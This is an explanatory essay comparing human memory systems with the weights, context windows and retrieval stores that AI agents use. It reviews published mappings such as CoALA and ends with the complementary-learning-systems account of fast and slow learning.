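# Human Memory Systems and Their Supposed Counterparts in Model Weights, Context Windows and Retrieval Stores

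## Human memory systems and the places an AI agent stores information

Psychologists and neuroscientists divide human memory into several systems that learn at different speeds, depend on different parts of the brain and can fail separately. When engineers who work with language models (programs that generate text by predicting it piece by piece) talk about memory, they may mean any of three things: the numbers that training has set inside the model, the text the model is currently processing, or a database of notes outside it. Explanations of AI often match these to human memory systems, calling what is stored in the trained model "long-term memory", the current conversation "working memory" and the notes "episodic memory".

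Comparing human memory with AI storage matters most for agents, which are language models that use tools such as a browser or a calendar to carry out long tasks. An agent can retain a lesson in its weights, its context window or a retrieval store. Anyone who wants to predict whether the agent will still apply that lesson tomorrow, or to remove it, needs to know where it is stored. Terms from human memory create expectations about how long a lesson lasts and how it can be removed. Whether those expectations hold depends on exactly which human memory system is compared with which storage place.

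### Declarative and nondeclarative memory

The standard division of human long-term memory is largely the work of the neuroscientist Larry Squire and his collaborators. In *Memory and Brain Systems*, Squire (2009) draws the main boundary between declarative memory, the capacity for conscious memory of facts and events, and nondeclarative memory, a collection of unconscious abilities such as skills and habits. A person using declarative memory brings something to mind and can usually state it. With nondeclarative memory, experience has changed what the person does, but they may have no sense of remembering. One event can leave both kinds of memory. In Squire's example, a child who is knocked down by a large dog may remember the event and also, separately, keep a fear of dogs, which they experience as a personality trait in adulthood.

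The terms "declarative" and "procedural" knowledge were used in artificial intelligence before they were applied to human memory. In an autobiographical essay, Squire (2020) recounts how he and his student Neal Cohen found that patients with amnesia could learn to read mirror-reversed words at a normal rate, although they remembered the task and the words poorly. The result reminded them of the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's distinction between "knowing how" and "knowing that". Cohen took the distinction to the cognitive scientist David Rumelhart and came back with the two terms from the AI literature, where they described different and equally useful ways to represent information. Cohen and Squire used them to make a claim about the brain. Writers who now apply the terms to AI agents also bring in meanings the terms acquired over forty years of neuroscience.

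The term "procedural" soon proved too narrow, because patients with amnesia also showed normal learning of kinds other than skills. In 1988 Squire and Stuart Zola-Morgan adopted "nondeclarative" as an umbrella term for both skills and these other kinds of learning. Procedural memory, the memory of how to do things, is now one of several branches of nondeclarative memory. The table lists the main branches and the brain structures that Squire's reviews connect with each.

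| Branch | Everyday example | Brain structures |
|---|---|---|
| Episodic memory (declarative) | Recalling a birthday dinner: who came, where everyone sat | Hippocampus and the cortex around it, in the medial temporal lobe |
| Semantic memory (declarative) | Stating that Lisbon is the capital of Portugal | The same structures at first, the neocortex in the long run |
| Skills and habits (nondeclarative) | Riding a bicycle; reaching for a light switch that the electrician has since moved | Striatum |
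| Priming (nondeclarative) | Naming a picture slightly faster the second time | Neocortex |
| Conditioned reflexes (nondeclarative) | Blinking at the click of the optician's machine, just before the puff of air | Cerebellum |
| Emotional learning (nondeclarative) | Unease near dogs after a bad encounter | Amygdala |

*The Cognitive Neuroscience of Human Memory Since H.M.* (Squire and Wixted, 2011) adds a few simpler forms of nondeclarative memory. (H.M. was a patient who could not form new memories of facts and events after brain surgery.) Through perceptual learning, a birdwatcher gets better at telling two similar calls apart. Habituation is why people stop hearing the refrigerator, and sensitisation is why they jump at small noises after a loud one.

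### The usual marks of each kind

Kinds of memory can be distinguished by their location in the brain or by their behaviour. Location is of no use for a machine, so behaviour matters more here. *Behavioral Signatures of Memory Resources for Language* (Divjak, Milin and colleagues, 2022) summarises the usual contrast between declarative and nondeclarative memory. Declarative learning is fast, and a single exposure can be enough, but access to what one has learned is slow, controlled and fallible. Nondeclarative learning is slow, while access is fast, automatic and reliable.

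People can learn one laboratory task in either way, so it shows several marks together. An experimenter presents eight pairs of objects, one pair at a time, and in each pair the same object is always the correct choice. Healthy volunteers memorise the answers in fewer than 80 trials. Squire and Wixted report that profoundly amnesic patients needed more than 1,000. The patients eventually chose correctly over 90% of the time, but they were not aware of what they had learned, and their performance collapsed when the experimenters changed the format of the task. Their knowledge was rigid, whereas the volunteers' was flexible, meaning that they could use it in ways they had not practised.

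Squire and Wixted also point out that a declarative memory is either true or false because it represents the world, while a nondeclarative memory is a disposition and so is neither. The adult who remembers a brown dog may be wrong about its colour. The same adult's fear may be excessive or a nuisance, but it cannot be factually wrong.

These marks do not always occur together. Slow learning is typical of habits and skills, but priming needs very little exposure. Squire describes patients who named objects about a tenth of a second faster if they had named them two or seven days before, although they were severely impaired at remembering the objects. Priming is also inflexible, and changing an object's size or shading weakens it. Quick learning alone is therefore poor evidence of declarative memory, and flexibility and awareness are better evidence.

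Some researchers object to the division between declarative and nondeclarative memory itself. *Differential effects of bilateral hippocampal CA3 damage on the implicit learning*, a study of patients with damage to part of the hippocampus, repeats a complaint, which it credits to Nadel, that it is circular to classify a task as nondeclarative because people with amnesia can do it. The circularity arises when their success is then used as evidence for a nondeclarative system. Divjak and colleagues note that declarative memory can sometimes support learning without awareness, and that nearly all complex skills outside the laboratory mix the two kinds, with declarative memory often more prominent early on. For example, a new clerk fills in an unfamiliar form by recalling instructions, but after a few hundred forms no longer needs to recall them. The two systems can be separated, but ordinary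 behaviour rarely relies on only one, so a comparison with machines should not require a sharper boundary than people have.

### Working memory

The memory systems described so far are all forms of long-term memory. *Conscious and Unconscious Memory Systems* (Squire and Dede, 2015) treats the distinction between working memory and long-term memory as a major one, and divides only long-term memory into declarative and nondeclarative forms. Working memory is the small amount of information that a person holds in mind while using it, such as a six-digit passcode they read on a phone and type into a laptop. Attention and silent repetition keep the digits available, and an interruption can make the person forget them.

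Working memory has a very small capacity, which Squire and Wixted put at three or four simple objects for visual material. *Cognitive neuroscience perspective on memory* (Sridhar, Khamaj and Asthana, 2023) describes a widely used model that divides working memory into a central executive, which directs attention; a "phonological loop" for speech sounds; a "visuospatial sketchpad" for images and locations; and the episodic buffer, a later addition that binds material from these and from long-term memory into chunks. The prefrontal and posterior parietal cortex are heavily involved, though Sridhar and colleagues stress that no single region houses working memory. Working memory is therefore as much an active process as a container, because it holds information in order to use it.

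### How a language model computes an output

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. Software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence, and runs the computation again. Two things determine the probabilities. One is the set of weights, written θ: the numbers, often many billions of them, that training has fixed. The other is the context, written C: all the text and other input that the model is processing at that moment. The whole arrangement fits in one expression:

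P(output | θ, C)

This is the probability of an output, given the weights and the context. For an output of several tokens, it equals the product P(x₁ | θ, C) × P(x₂ | θ, C, x₁) × P(x₃ | θ, C, x₁, x₂) and so on, because each token also depends on the tokens before it.

Apart from chance in token selection, the expression depends only on θ and C, so an agent's past can affect its next output only through them. *AI Meets Brain* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls language models "natively stateless", meaning that each run is independent of the one before. A conversation with a chatbot seems continuous because the surrounding software includes the earlier turns in C each time.

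The context window is the limit on C, the most a model can read at one time. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a range of 128,000 to one million tokens for the expanded windows of recent models. A million tokens is the length of several long novels, far more than the three or four objects that human working memory can hold.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of similar layers. Each token's position has a vector, a long list of numbers that represents what the model has computed about that position so far. Each layer has two main parts, and both update these vectors.

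Attention moves information between positions. For each position, the layer computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. It compares the query at position i with the key at every position up to and including i, turns the scores into proportions that add up to one, and adds a mixture of the values in those proportions to position i. In the text "The user moved to Lisbon. The weather in her city", attention lets the vector at "city" take in information from the vector at "Lisbon". The software usually stores the keys and values in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them for each new token. Liang and colleagues treat this cache as the physical form of the model's working memory.

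The other part is the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms the information at each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix of weights, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Once "Lisbon" has reached the vector at "city", an MLP can add what training has associated with Lisbon, such as Portugal or mild winters. Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, cite several studies in support of this account. Meng and colleagues traced factual associations to particular MLP layers, Geva and colleagues described such layers as key-value memories, and Yao and colleagues reported that ordinary fine-tuning mostly changes attention, which gives access to stored knowledge, rather than the knowledge itself.

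Attention and the MLP each have their own weights, all of which belong to θ, and both operate on whatever C contains. The division between them separates two operations and does not match the division between weights and context. They are therefore not two memory systems, with facts in the MLP and the current situation in attention.

### What training, fine-tuning, adapters and retrieval change

Training sets the model's weights, θ. It shows the model a stretch of text, measures the probability the model gave each token that actually came next, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have raised that probability. Each step replaces θ with θ − η∇L, where L is the prediction error, ∇L is the direction in which L grows fastest, and η is a small step size. The developer stops after a very large number of steps, and θ stays fixed in normal use.

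Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, typically on a much smaller and more specialised set of examples. It changes the same weights as the original training, by the same kind of step. An adapter is a variant that uses fewer computing resources, because training leaves the original weights unchanged and sets only a small number of additional ones. In LoRA, the most common type, a weight matrix W becomes W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. An adapter of rank 16 adds a 4,096 by 16 matrix and a 16 by 4,096 matrix, which together hold about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% of the original. An adapter is part of θ while it is attached, but an engineer can detach it and recover the original model exactly, whereas nothing in a human brain can be removed so cleanly.

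Retrieval leaves θ alone. A retrieval store is a collection of records outside the model, and the surrounding software copies selected records into the context window. Jiang and colleagues formalise the arrangement. Without their time subscripts, it is roughly

y ~ f_θ(φ(o, s) ⊕ ψ(M; q))

Here o is what the agent currently observes, s is other information about its state, and φ puts these into a form the model can process. M is the store, q is a search query, and ψ returns the records that match. ⊕ joins those records to the rest of the text, most simply by placing them in front of it, and f_θ is the model with its weights fixed. The software commonly finds matches by converting the records and query into vectors and taking the few records whose vectors are nearest to the query's. Afterwards the agent may add, revise or delete records in the store.

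Of the three stores, only the weights (θ) and the context (C) appear in P(output | θ, C), so the retrieval store affects an output only when some of its contents become part of C. Xu and colleagues base their whole analysis on this. They sort every technique by whether it changes θ (training, fine-tuning, persistent adapters) or C (prompts, retrieval, files of instructions), and they note that an agent which learns only through C has the same weights after a thousand sessions as it had at the first. They compare such an agent to a person who writes a lesson in a diary and must consult it to benefit, whereas a person who has internalised the lesson has it available everywhere. The comparison is fair about persistence but less fair about how the information is used, since a model can apply a retrieved page ingeniously, and Xu and colleagues concede that a frozen model may work out or apply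 an abstract rule from its context.

Either route can make a large difference without the other. *Externalise the Memory* (2026), a study of where an embodied agent's experience should be stored, kept an agent's weights fixed, including its adapter, and added retrieval. Success rose by 34 percentage points, though this comparison was exploratory and not one of the study's pre-registered tests. A change in C alone can evidently produce much of what one might call learning.

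### One fact and one skill in three stores

Suppose a user types "I moved to Lisbon last month" during a conversation. The model can use this fact immediately, after a single mention, because the sentence is in its context window. If the user then asks for a dentist, attention carries information from "Lisbon" to the positions where the model is forming its answer, and the model suggests dentists in Lisbon. It can also apply the fact to matters the sentence didn't mention, such as the time zone of a meeting. The software starts the next conversation with a new context window, which doesn't contain the fact.

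With a retrieval store, the agent can write a dated record such as "User moved to Lisbon". Jiang and colleagues describe a class of systems that maintain user profiles this way across sessions. When the user asks for a dentist again a week later, the search returns the record, the software copies it into the context window, and the rest proceeds as before. But if the user asks which shops will be closed on Monday, the search may rank other records higher, and the model may then answer for the wrong country even though the right record is in the store. On the other hand, anyone with access can read the record, correct it when the user moves to Porto, or delete it.

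Putting the same fact into the weights takes more effort. A developer would normally fine-tune the model on many phrasings of it, with questions and answers, until the model produced "Lisbon" with nothing about the move in its context. The fact could not then be read from any particular number in θ, and updating it after the move to Porto would require more training or one of the newer methods that edit facts in the weights directly. One set of weights also usually serves every user, though a separate adapter for each person avoids that problem. Xu and colleagues favour learning in weights where it is safe, but they cite a comparison in which retrieval was particularly effective for supplying facts.

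A skill, such as filling in a company's travel-expense form, can be stored in any of the three places. Suppose the project code belongs in the box marked "Reference", and the box marked "Code" must stay empty. The context window could hold a page of instructions or a few completed forms for the model to follow. This is in-context learning, a change in behaviour that comes from material in the context window, with no change to the weights. In a retrieval store, the skill can be a written procedure or a program. Liang and colleagues describe a skill library that files executable code under a description of what the code does, so an agent can search for a skill much as it would search for a fact. Storing the skill in the weights would require fine-tuning on perhaps several hundred correctly completed forms. The model would then leave "Code" empty without being told to, but it might not be able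 to state the rule, because the training examples only showed the rule being applied.

In a person, a new address and the skill of filling in a familiar form normally end up in different memory systems, and the person has little control over this. An agent's developer can put either one in the weights, the context window or the retrieval store, so the difference between facts and skills cannot by itself settle which store corresponds to which kind of human memory. Other criteria, such as how quickly something is learned and how flexibly it can be used, do not obviously agree. A sentence in the context window is available after one exposure and can be used flexibly, much like a declarative memory. Weights change gradually over many examples, much like a habit, yet they also let a model with an empty context state that Lisbon is the capital of Portugal. A retrieval store may hold both a dated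 record of an event and a program for filling in a form. It is unclear whether the human division between what a person can recall and state and what shows only in performance falls between any two of these stores.

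## Published mappings and where they contradict each other

Many researchers have assigned a human memory system to each of the three stores. They mostly agree that the context window resembles working memory, but some call the weights procedural memory and others call them semantic memory. This disagreement is serious in Squire's division, where semantic memory is declarative and procedural memory is not. It arises largely because researchers use different criteria, often without stating them.

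### Weights as procedural memory

*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) sets out the most influential of these mappings, a framework called CoALA. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) describes CoALA as the standard reference on agent memory. The framework gives an agent a working memory and three long-term memories: episodic, semantic and procedural.

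These modules come from Soar, a computer model of human thought that dates from the 1980s. Soar runs on productions, which are rules that pair a condition with an action. A thermostat could use the production "if the temperature is below 70 degrees and the furnace is off, turn on the furnace". Soar's working memory holds the current situation, its semantic memory holds facts, its episodic memory holds sequences of past behaviour, and its procedural memory holds the productions.

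Sumers and colleagues argue that a language model resembles a very large set of productions. Given a prompt X, the model assigns a probability P(Yᵢ | X) to each possible continuation Yᵢ, so it acts like a collection of rules of the form X → X Yᵢ, each with its own probability. Productions belong in procedural memory, and the weights determine the model's productions, so CoALA classes the weights as procedural memory. This classification is based on the weights' role in the agent, which is to transform whatever the prompt contains, and not on evidence that models learn the way people learn habits. On this view, the weights that let a model complete "The capital of Portugal is" with "Lisbon" count as procedural memory, although a person who completes the same sentence uses semantic memory.

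CoALA sorts the contents of retrieval stores differently, by what they describe. Wikipedia or a game manual is semantic memory, a record of an earlier game is episodic memory, and a searchable library of program code is procedural memory. A note such as "there is no dishwasher in kitchen", which an agent writes after failing a household task, is semantic. Fine-tuning always updates procedural memory in CoALA, even if the training examples are all facts.

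Wheeler and Jeunen (2025), in *Procedural Memory Is Not All You Need*, also classify what a language model learns in training as procedural memory, comparing training with piano practice. Repetition strengthens connections in the basal ganglia, a group of brain structures that includes the striatum, and training likewise adjusts a model until it completes patterns automatically. They conclude that a language model will do badly in "wicked" environments, where rules shift and feedback is ambiguous. For example, a shopper who leaves a website after seeing its recommendations may be dissatisfied, distracted or undecided. They propose letting the model write the text and adding separate semantic and associative modules that learn which actions work for which users.

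The piano comparison is not decisive, because slow learning is not unique to skills. The neocortex, which holds semantic knowledge, is also a slow learner according to *The AI Hippocampus* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2026). Wheeler and Jeunen also complain that models return incorrect facts. Squire and Wixted point out that a nondeclarative memory is neither true nor false, so a store that produces false statements is behaving, in that respect, like declarative memory. Wheeler and Jeunen withhold the word "semantic" because, they note, a model contains no discrete node for a fact such as "User X prefers eco-friendly products" and no explicit hierarchy of concepts. But this is a requirement about format, and human semantic memory may not meet it either, since the neocortex stores knowledge in a distributed form.

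### Weights as semantic memory

Xu and colleagues call the weights semantic memory and the external store episodic memory. Their table describes semantic memory as permanent, written by the original training, and able to generalise by rules. They add a fourth type, "experiential" memory, for lasting changes that an agent's own experience produces after release, such as by fine-tuning. Base weights and later changes to them are the same kind of number, so the distinction between semantic and experiential memory depends on when the learning happened and what it drew on. Human semantic memory has no such distinction, because people keep adding general knowledge from their own experience throughout life.

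Jia and colleagues compare the weights with the neocortex, the retrieval store with the hippocampus, and "agentic memory", the persistent state an agent uses to plan and act, with the prefrontal cortex. The comparison with the neocortex suggests that the weights hold semantic memory, though they also mention skills. Yet they call the weights "implicit memory", a term they trace to psychology, where it refers to memories that people use unconsciously. Their definition includes facts and common sense, which psychologists would normally class as explicit. In engineering, "implicit" seems to have come to mean that an engineer cannot read a fact off the weights, even if the model can produce it when prompted.

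Jia and colleagues compare retrieval stores to the hippocampus, which they describe as an index that binds together parts of an experience stored across the neocortex. The comparison is imperfect because a retrieval store usually contains the full text of each record, and an engineer could connect the same records to another model.

Some authors merge systems that neuroscientists keep apart. Liang and colleagues cautiously compare the weights with "abstract long-term memory", but write that in agents, episodic memory conveys procedural knowledge of "how to do things". *Memory in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a single category called "procedural/episodic memory". The merger is understandable because a log of the tools an agent used records an event and also shows how to repeat the task. In people, however, remembering a piano lesson is separate from being able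 to play, as the amnesic patients who learned mirror reading show. *Real AGI*, an online post that defines artificial general intelligence, lists "semantic memory/habit learning" as one human system, with weight updates as its machine equivalent. This removes the contradiction about the weights only because it drops the distinction between declarative and nondeclarative memory.

### The mappings compared

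Three papers from 2026, two surveys and a perspective article, rely less on matching each store with one human system. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, classifies memories by type and, separately, by storage form. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half*, also treat where a memory is stored and what type it is as independent. Leung, Shen and Ye (2026), in *Procedural Memory for Language Agents*, allow procedural memory to exist in weights, in templates drawn from experience, or in explicit diagrams of a task.

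| Source | Year | Weights | Context window | Retrieval store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sumers and colleagues (CoALA) | 2023 | Procedural | Part of working memory | Episodic, semantic or procedural, by content |
| Wheeler and Jeunen | 2025 | Procedural | None assigned | A flawed form of episodic; semantic module to be added |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2025 | "Parametric", with no human system named | Working | "External", or "procedural/episodic" for replayed events |
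| Liang and colleagues | 2025 | Abstract long-term memory | Working | "Explicit external memory"; episodic or semantic in agents |
| Jia and colleagues | 2026 | "Implicit memory"; neocortex | Working memory, within "agentic memory"; prefrontal cortex | "Explicit memory"; hippocampus |
| Xu and colleagues | 2026 | Semantic, or "experiential" if changed after release | Working | Episodic |
| Du | 2026 | None assigned | Working | Episodic, semantic or procedural, by content |
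| Huang and colleagues | 2026 | No fixed type | Mainly working | No fixed type |
| Leung and colleagues | 2026 | Procedural, in implicit form | None assigned | Semantic, episodic or procedural, by content |

The context window column is the most consistent, but its entries differ in scope. Du counts whatever fits in the window as working memory. In CoALA, working memory is a larger set of variables that persists between runs of the model, and the software builds each prompt from part of it. An agent booking a trip could keep a list of rejected hotels in working memory without including it in every prompt.

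### Five criteria behind the labels

The published mappings are based on at least five criteria. The first is type of content (facts, events or procedures), which determines most of the labels for retrieval stores. The second is duration, or whether information lasts beyond the end of a session. The third is speed of writing, or whether learning takes one exposure or repetition, which is the basis of the piano comparison. The fourth is ability to report, or whether the system can state what it has learned. In people, this criterion comes closest to Squire's own boundary. The fifth is physical location, which compares parts of the machine with parts of the brain. The next table shows which human system each criterion favours when applied separately.

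| Criterion | Weights | Context window | Retrieval store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of content | Facts and skills: semantic and procedural | Anything: no single match | Anything: episodic, semantic or procedural |
| Duration | Until further training: any long-term system | Until the software drops the text: working | Until someone deletes the record: any long-term system |
| Speed of writing | Usually slow, over many examples: procedural, or gradually acquired semantic | Immediate: working | Immediate, in one operation: episodic |
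| Ability to report | Mixed: many facts, but not every trained rule | High: working or declarative | None before retrieval, high afterwards: declarative |
| Physical location | Spread through the network: neocortex, loosely | Input text and a temporary cache: working, loosely | Separate files: hippocampus, loosely, or a diary |

Duration does not distinguish semantic from procedural memory, because both last for years. Speed of learning is little better. Skills normally need practice, but general knowledge can also build up slowly, although a person can learn the capital of Portugal from hearing it once. Authors who rely on these two criteria can therefore agree about how training works and still choose opposite labels for the weights. The type of content and whether it can be reported could separate the two systems, but the weights give mixed results on both.

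Location also fails as a basis for comparison, because semantic memory and habits depend on different parts of the brain, and a transformer has no known equivalent of that separation. The popular comparison between a model's weights and synapses is less helpful than it looks, because even in people, storage in connection strengths does not imply long-term memory. Liang and colleagues report that the brain can hold short-term memories in the strength of synaptic connections, with little or no continuing activity, and can reactivate them when needed.

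In *Position*, Pink, Wu and colleagues (2025) used a similar scoring exercise to try to show that agents lack a complete episodic memory. They scored five properties: long-term storage, explicit use in answers or reasoning, learning from a single exposure, memory for a specific instance, and memory for its context, such as when and why it happened. In their scheme, human episodic memory has all five properties. Working memory has all except long-term storage, semantic memory has only long-term storage and explicit use, and procedural memory has only long-term storage.

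In their scores, methods that keep information in the context window have every property except long-term storage, which exactly matches human working memory. Efficient fine-tuning has long-term storage and explicit use, which exactly matches semantic memory. Ordinary retrieval matches no human system. It has long-term storage and explicit use, lacks memory for context, and is marked uncertain on the other two properties. The uncertainty about single exposures partly reflects a lack of testing, since adding a record to a store takes only one operation.

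Under this scoring, the weights count as semantic memory, but only because fine-tuning has a mark for explicit use. Without that mark, its profile would match that of procedural memory. Pink and colleagues count a memory as explicit if the agent can answer direct questions about it or use it in explicit reasoning. Whether a fine-tuned model can do so may depend on what it learned. For example, the model trained on expense forms might follow its rule without being able to state it.

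The scores also vary with the method of changing the weights, so a single label for "the weights" hides real differences. Pink and colleagues are unsure whether knowledge editing, which alters selected facts directly, gives explicit use. They credit context distillation, which trains a model to behave as if certain text were in its context, with memory for specific instances.

### Retrieved text is both external and contextual

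Retrieval creates another problem for any one-to-one mapping. Once the software copies the record "User moved to Lisbon" into the prompt, the text is in two places. The original stays in the external store until someone deletes it, while the copy is part of the context and disappears with it. The model processes the copy as it would the same words from the user. Zhang and colleagues call this the "dual identity" problem and note that researchers disagree about whether to classify retrieved documents as external or contextual memory.

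CoALA describes retrieval as a transfer from long-term memory into working memory. This resembles a classic account of human memory, which Liang and colleagues summarise, in which a person brings long-term information back into short-term memory to use it. But people partly reconstruct what they recall. They fill gaps in a remembered event with general knowledge, which sometimes distorts it, and recalling a memory can strengthen, weaken or change it. Software normally copies a record word for word and leaves the original unchanged. An agent can rewrite its records afterwards, but only through a separate operation that a developer has to provide.

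The two identities matter in practice because they correspond to different faults. If the agent recommends a dentist in the wrong city, the search may have missed the record, or the model may have made poor use of a record the search did find. Poor use is more common when the relevant text is in the middle of a long prompt. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend measuring separately whether the search finds the right evidence, whether the answer is faithful to that evidence, and whether performance changes when testers move the same evidence to the beginning, middle or end of the prompt.

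They also give rules for attributing a behaviour to a store:

- If the model still answers reliably with retrieval, tools and stored sessions switched off, the source is parametric memory, meaning the weights.
- If the answer requires information in the current context and is sensitive to its position and length, the source is contextual memory.
- If the answer depends on search results and the agent can cite the passage, the source is external memory.
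- If consistent behaviour requires the agent to replay structured records of events from earlier turns or sessions, the source is procedural/episodic memory.

These rules are more useful than a human memory label because a tester can apply them. They work less well when a behaviour needs two stores together. For instance, a retrieved tax rule helps only if the weights enable the model to apply it. Switching off retrieval would show that the rule was necessary, but not that it was sufficient.

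The copying step also affects the mappings that add new kinds of memory. Wheeler and Jeunen's semantic module puts its conclusions at the start of the prompt. Leung and colleagues store procedures as a graph of goals, and their software turns the relevant part into text and adds it to the context. In both designs the model receives text, whatever the module is called.

### The defence of the labels as engineering tools

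Engineers can reply that they never meant the labels to describe biology. Leung and colleagues call the division into semantic, episodic and procedural memory "a useful idealization rather than a strict biological taxonomy". Wheeler and Jeunen defend their modules as practical engineering choices and do not claim that these copy the brain.

The work by Leung and colleagues shows how the label "procedural memory" can help. A language model may have plenty of information about a diamond axe in the game Minecraft and still fail to make one. The player needs diamonds and sticks, mining diamonds requires an iron pickaxe, and making the pickaxe requires iron ingots, which require ore, fuel and a furnace. Models often get the steps wrong, for example by trying to smelt a diamond. Neither an encyclopedia of facts nor a log of earlier games would necessarily fix this. The researchers asked what procedural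 memory the agent had, and this led them to a missing component, an explicit record of which goals must come before others. For the Minecraft version, a language model extracted the goals and their prerequisites from 514 wiki pages and 859 recipe files.

A label can also improve an agent by leading engineers to set different rules for different records, whether or not the brain follows those rules. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* criticises CoALA for naming semantic and episodic memory without giving them different rules for updating or forgetting. In the paper's example, a general claim about the quality of LoRA training should stay until better evidence replaces it, whereas the event "user corrected me about LoRA yesterday" should fade unless it becomes part of a lasting pattern. In Du's example of such a pattern, a user corrects the date format on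 January 5, January 12 and February 1, and an agent could replace the three events with the general record "user prefers DD/MM/YYYY".

The defence is convincing for design, but it limits what the labels can predict. Leung and colleagues value their goal graphs because people can inspect and edit them. Human procedural memory is nearly the opposite, since a skilled cyclist cannot describe the adjustments that keep the bicycle upright. A written list of prerequisites is closer to declarative memory by Squire's criteria, even though it describes how to do something. The label "procedural" helps an engineer see what the list is for, but it is no reason to expect the rigidity, slow learning or lack of awareness that psychologists associate with human skills.

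### What a survey of usage can show

A survey can show how common each label is and how usage changes over time. Huang and colleagues searched Google Scholar for terms such as "agent memory" and "long-term memory", went through major conference proceedings and journals, and selected 218 papers from 2023 to 2025. They sorted the papers by where the memory was stored, what type it was, and whether it served the user or the agent's own tasks. A paper could involve several types of memory, so the counts by type add up to more than 218.

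Counts of this kind show how researchers use a label, not whether it is correct. Most researchers could call a retrieval store episodic memory even if it did not behave like human episodic memory. The counts also depend on the search terms, which favour papers that explicitly discuss memory and could miss work on fine-tuning that never uses the word, even though the fine-tuning changes what a model retains. Some classifications are the surveyors' own. Huang and colleagues classify systems that briefly hold recent video frames as sensory memory, while acknowledging that the designers rarely use that name.

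Agreement between papers is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the authors read one another and draw on the same psychology. Huang and colleagues cite CoALA when they introduce human memory as a framework for agents, and CoALA took its categories from Soar, whose designers had built on psychological theories. This borrowing was deliberate, although Du suggests that agent designers often reproduce the structure of human memory unconsciously. Researchers therefore created part of the resemblance between agent modules and human memory systems, and it cannot count as an independent discovery that the two are organised alike.

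## Theoretical arguments: fast and slow learning

Showing that every learner faces a problem that takes two kinds of memory to solve would support the comparison better than pointing out resemblances. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) made this kind of argument about the brain in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*. Their theory is more directly relevant to machines than a comparison of anatomy can be, because it rests partly on simulations with artificial neural networks that learned by small changes to their weights, as language models do.

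The theory starts from a puzzle about amnesia. Damage to the hippocampus and surrounding structures removes recent memories but spares remote ones, and in some severe cases the affected period reaches back 15 years or more. Old memories evidently come to depend on the neocortex instead. The puzzle is why the brain doesn't store them there at once, and why the change takes years.

### Why one fast network overwrites what it knows

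Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen used a neural network to simulate an experiment in which a learner memorises a list of word pairs, such as locomotive–dishtowel, and then a second list that gives the same first words new partners, such as locomotive–banana. People gradually forget some of the first list as they learn the second, but they still recall more than half of it when their performance on the second list stops improving. The network lost virtually all of the first list before it got any of the second right, even though an extra input marked which list was current. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, or catastrophic interference.

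This happens because the network keeps every pair in the same weights. A training step that makes "banana" more likely after "locomotive" changes weights that also help to produce "dishtowel" and "street", and does nothing to preserve those older answers. A designer can limit the damage by giving different items internal patterns that overlap less, but the network then generalises less well, because it applies what it has learned about one thing to another only where their patterns overlap.

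McClelland and colleagues showed the value of overlap by rerunning a simulation by David Rumelhart. The network learned facts about plants and animals, such as that a robin can fly. After 500 passes through the mixed facts, its internal patterns for the robin and the canary had become similar, as had those for the two fish, and the patterns for all the animals differed clearly from those for the plants. The researchers then taught the network only what kind of thing a sparrow is. When tested on questions about sparrows that were not in its training, it gave the answers that were true of both robins and canaries.

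Next they taught the network about an exception, the penguin, which is a bird that swims and cannot fly. With focused training, on penguins alone, the network learned this quickly but began to treat all animals, and to a lesser extent plants, as swimmers that cannot fly. With interleaved training, which mixed the penguin examples in with everything else, learning took much longer but disrupted very little of the network's existing knowledge.

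McClelland and colleagues give two general reasons why such learning has to be slow. The first is statistical. Suppose a weight w should record how strongly two features go together, and x is the evidence from the current experience. A simple learning rule is

w ← w + ε(x − w)

where ε is the learning rate. If ε is 1, each experience replaces everything before it. If ε is 0.01, the latest experience contributes 1%, and w stays close to an average over the last few hundred. A learner whose only bird today was a penguin should not conclude that birds cannot fly. The second reason is that a training step computes the best change for each weight on the assumption that the others stay put. They all move at once, so large steps undo one another. Neither reason depends on the details of the brain, and both apply to a transformer.

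### How the hippocampus teaches the cortex

An animal sometimes has to learn from a single experience, too quickly for slow learning. In *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?*, Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland (2016) give the example of an animal that narrowly escapes a lion at a watering hole and should avoid the place from then on. Storing this lesson in the cortex at once, however, could disrupt what the animal knows about other, harmless creatures.

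In the theory, the hippocampus solves the problem by storing the event separately. The experience produces a pattern of activity across the neocortex, and connections carry a compressed version of it to the hippocampus. There it activates a small, distinctive set of neurons, so that even similar events use largely different ones (pattern separation). The connections among the active neurons strengthen quickly, so a fragment of the event, such as the sight of the watering hole, can later reactivate the whole set (pattern completion). Return connections then re-create the original pattern in the neocortex.

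Each re-creation of a memory also changes the cortical connections a little. Re-creation can happen when the animal needs the memory, or during rest and sleep, when it is called replay. New events recur among older ones, so the cortex receives the same kind of interleaved training that protected the network's knowledge of other birds. The cortex gradually becomes able to produce the memory without the hippocampus, a process called consolidation.

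The process also explains how an episode can turn into a fact. McClelland and colleagues imagine someone who watches Neil Armstrong step onto the moon on television during a family reunion for a grandfather's 70th birthday. Over the years, the person hears Armstrong's words again in many settings, most of them unrelated to the party. The cortex accumulates what the repetitions share, so the person can still quote Armstrong but may no longer remember where they first heard the words.

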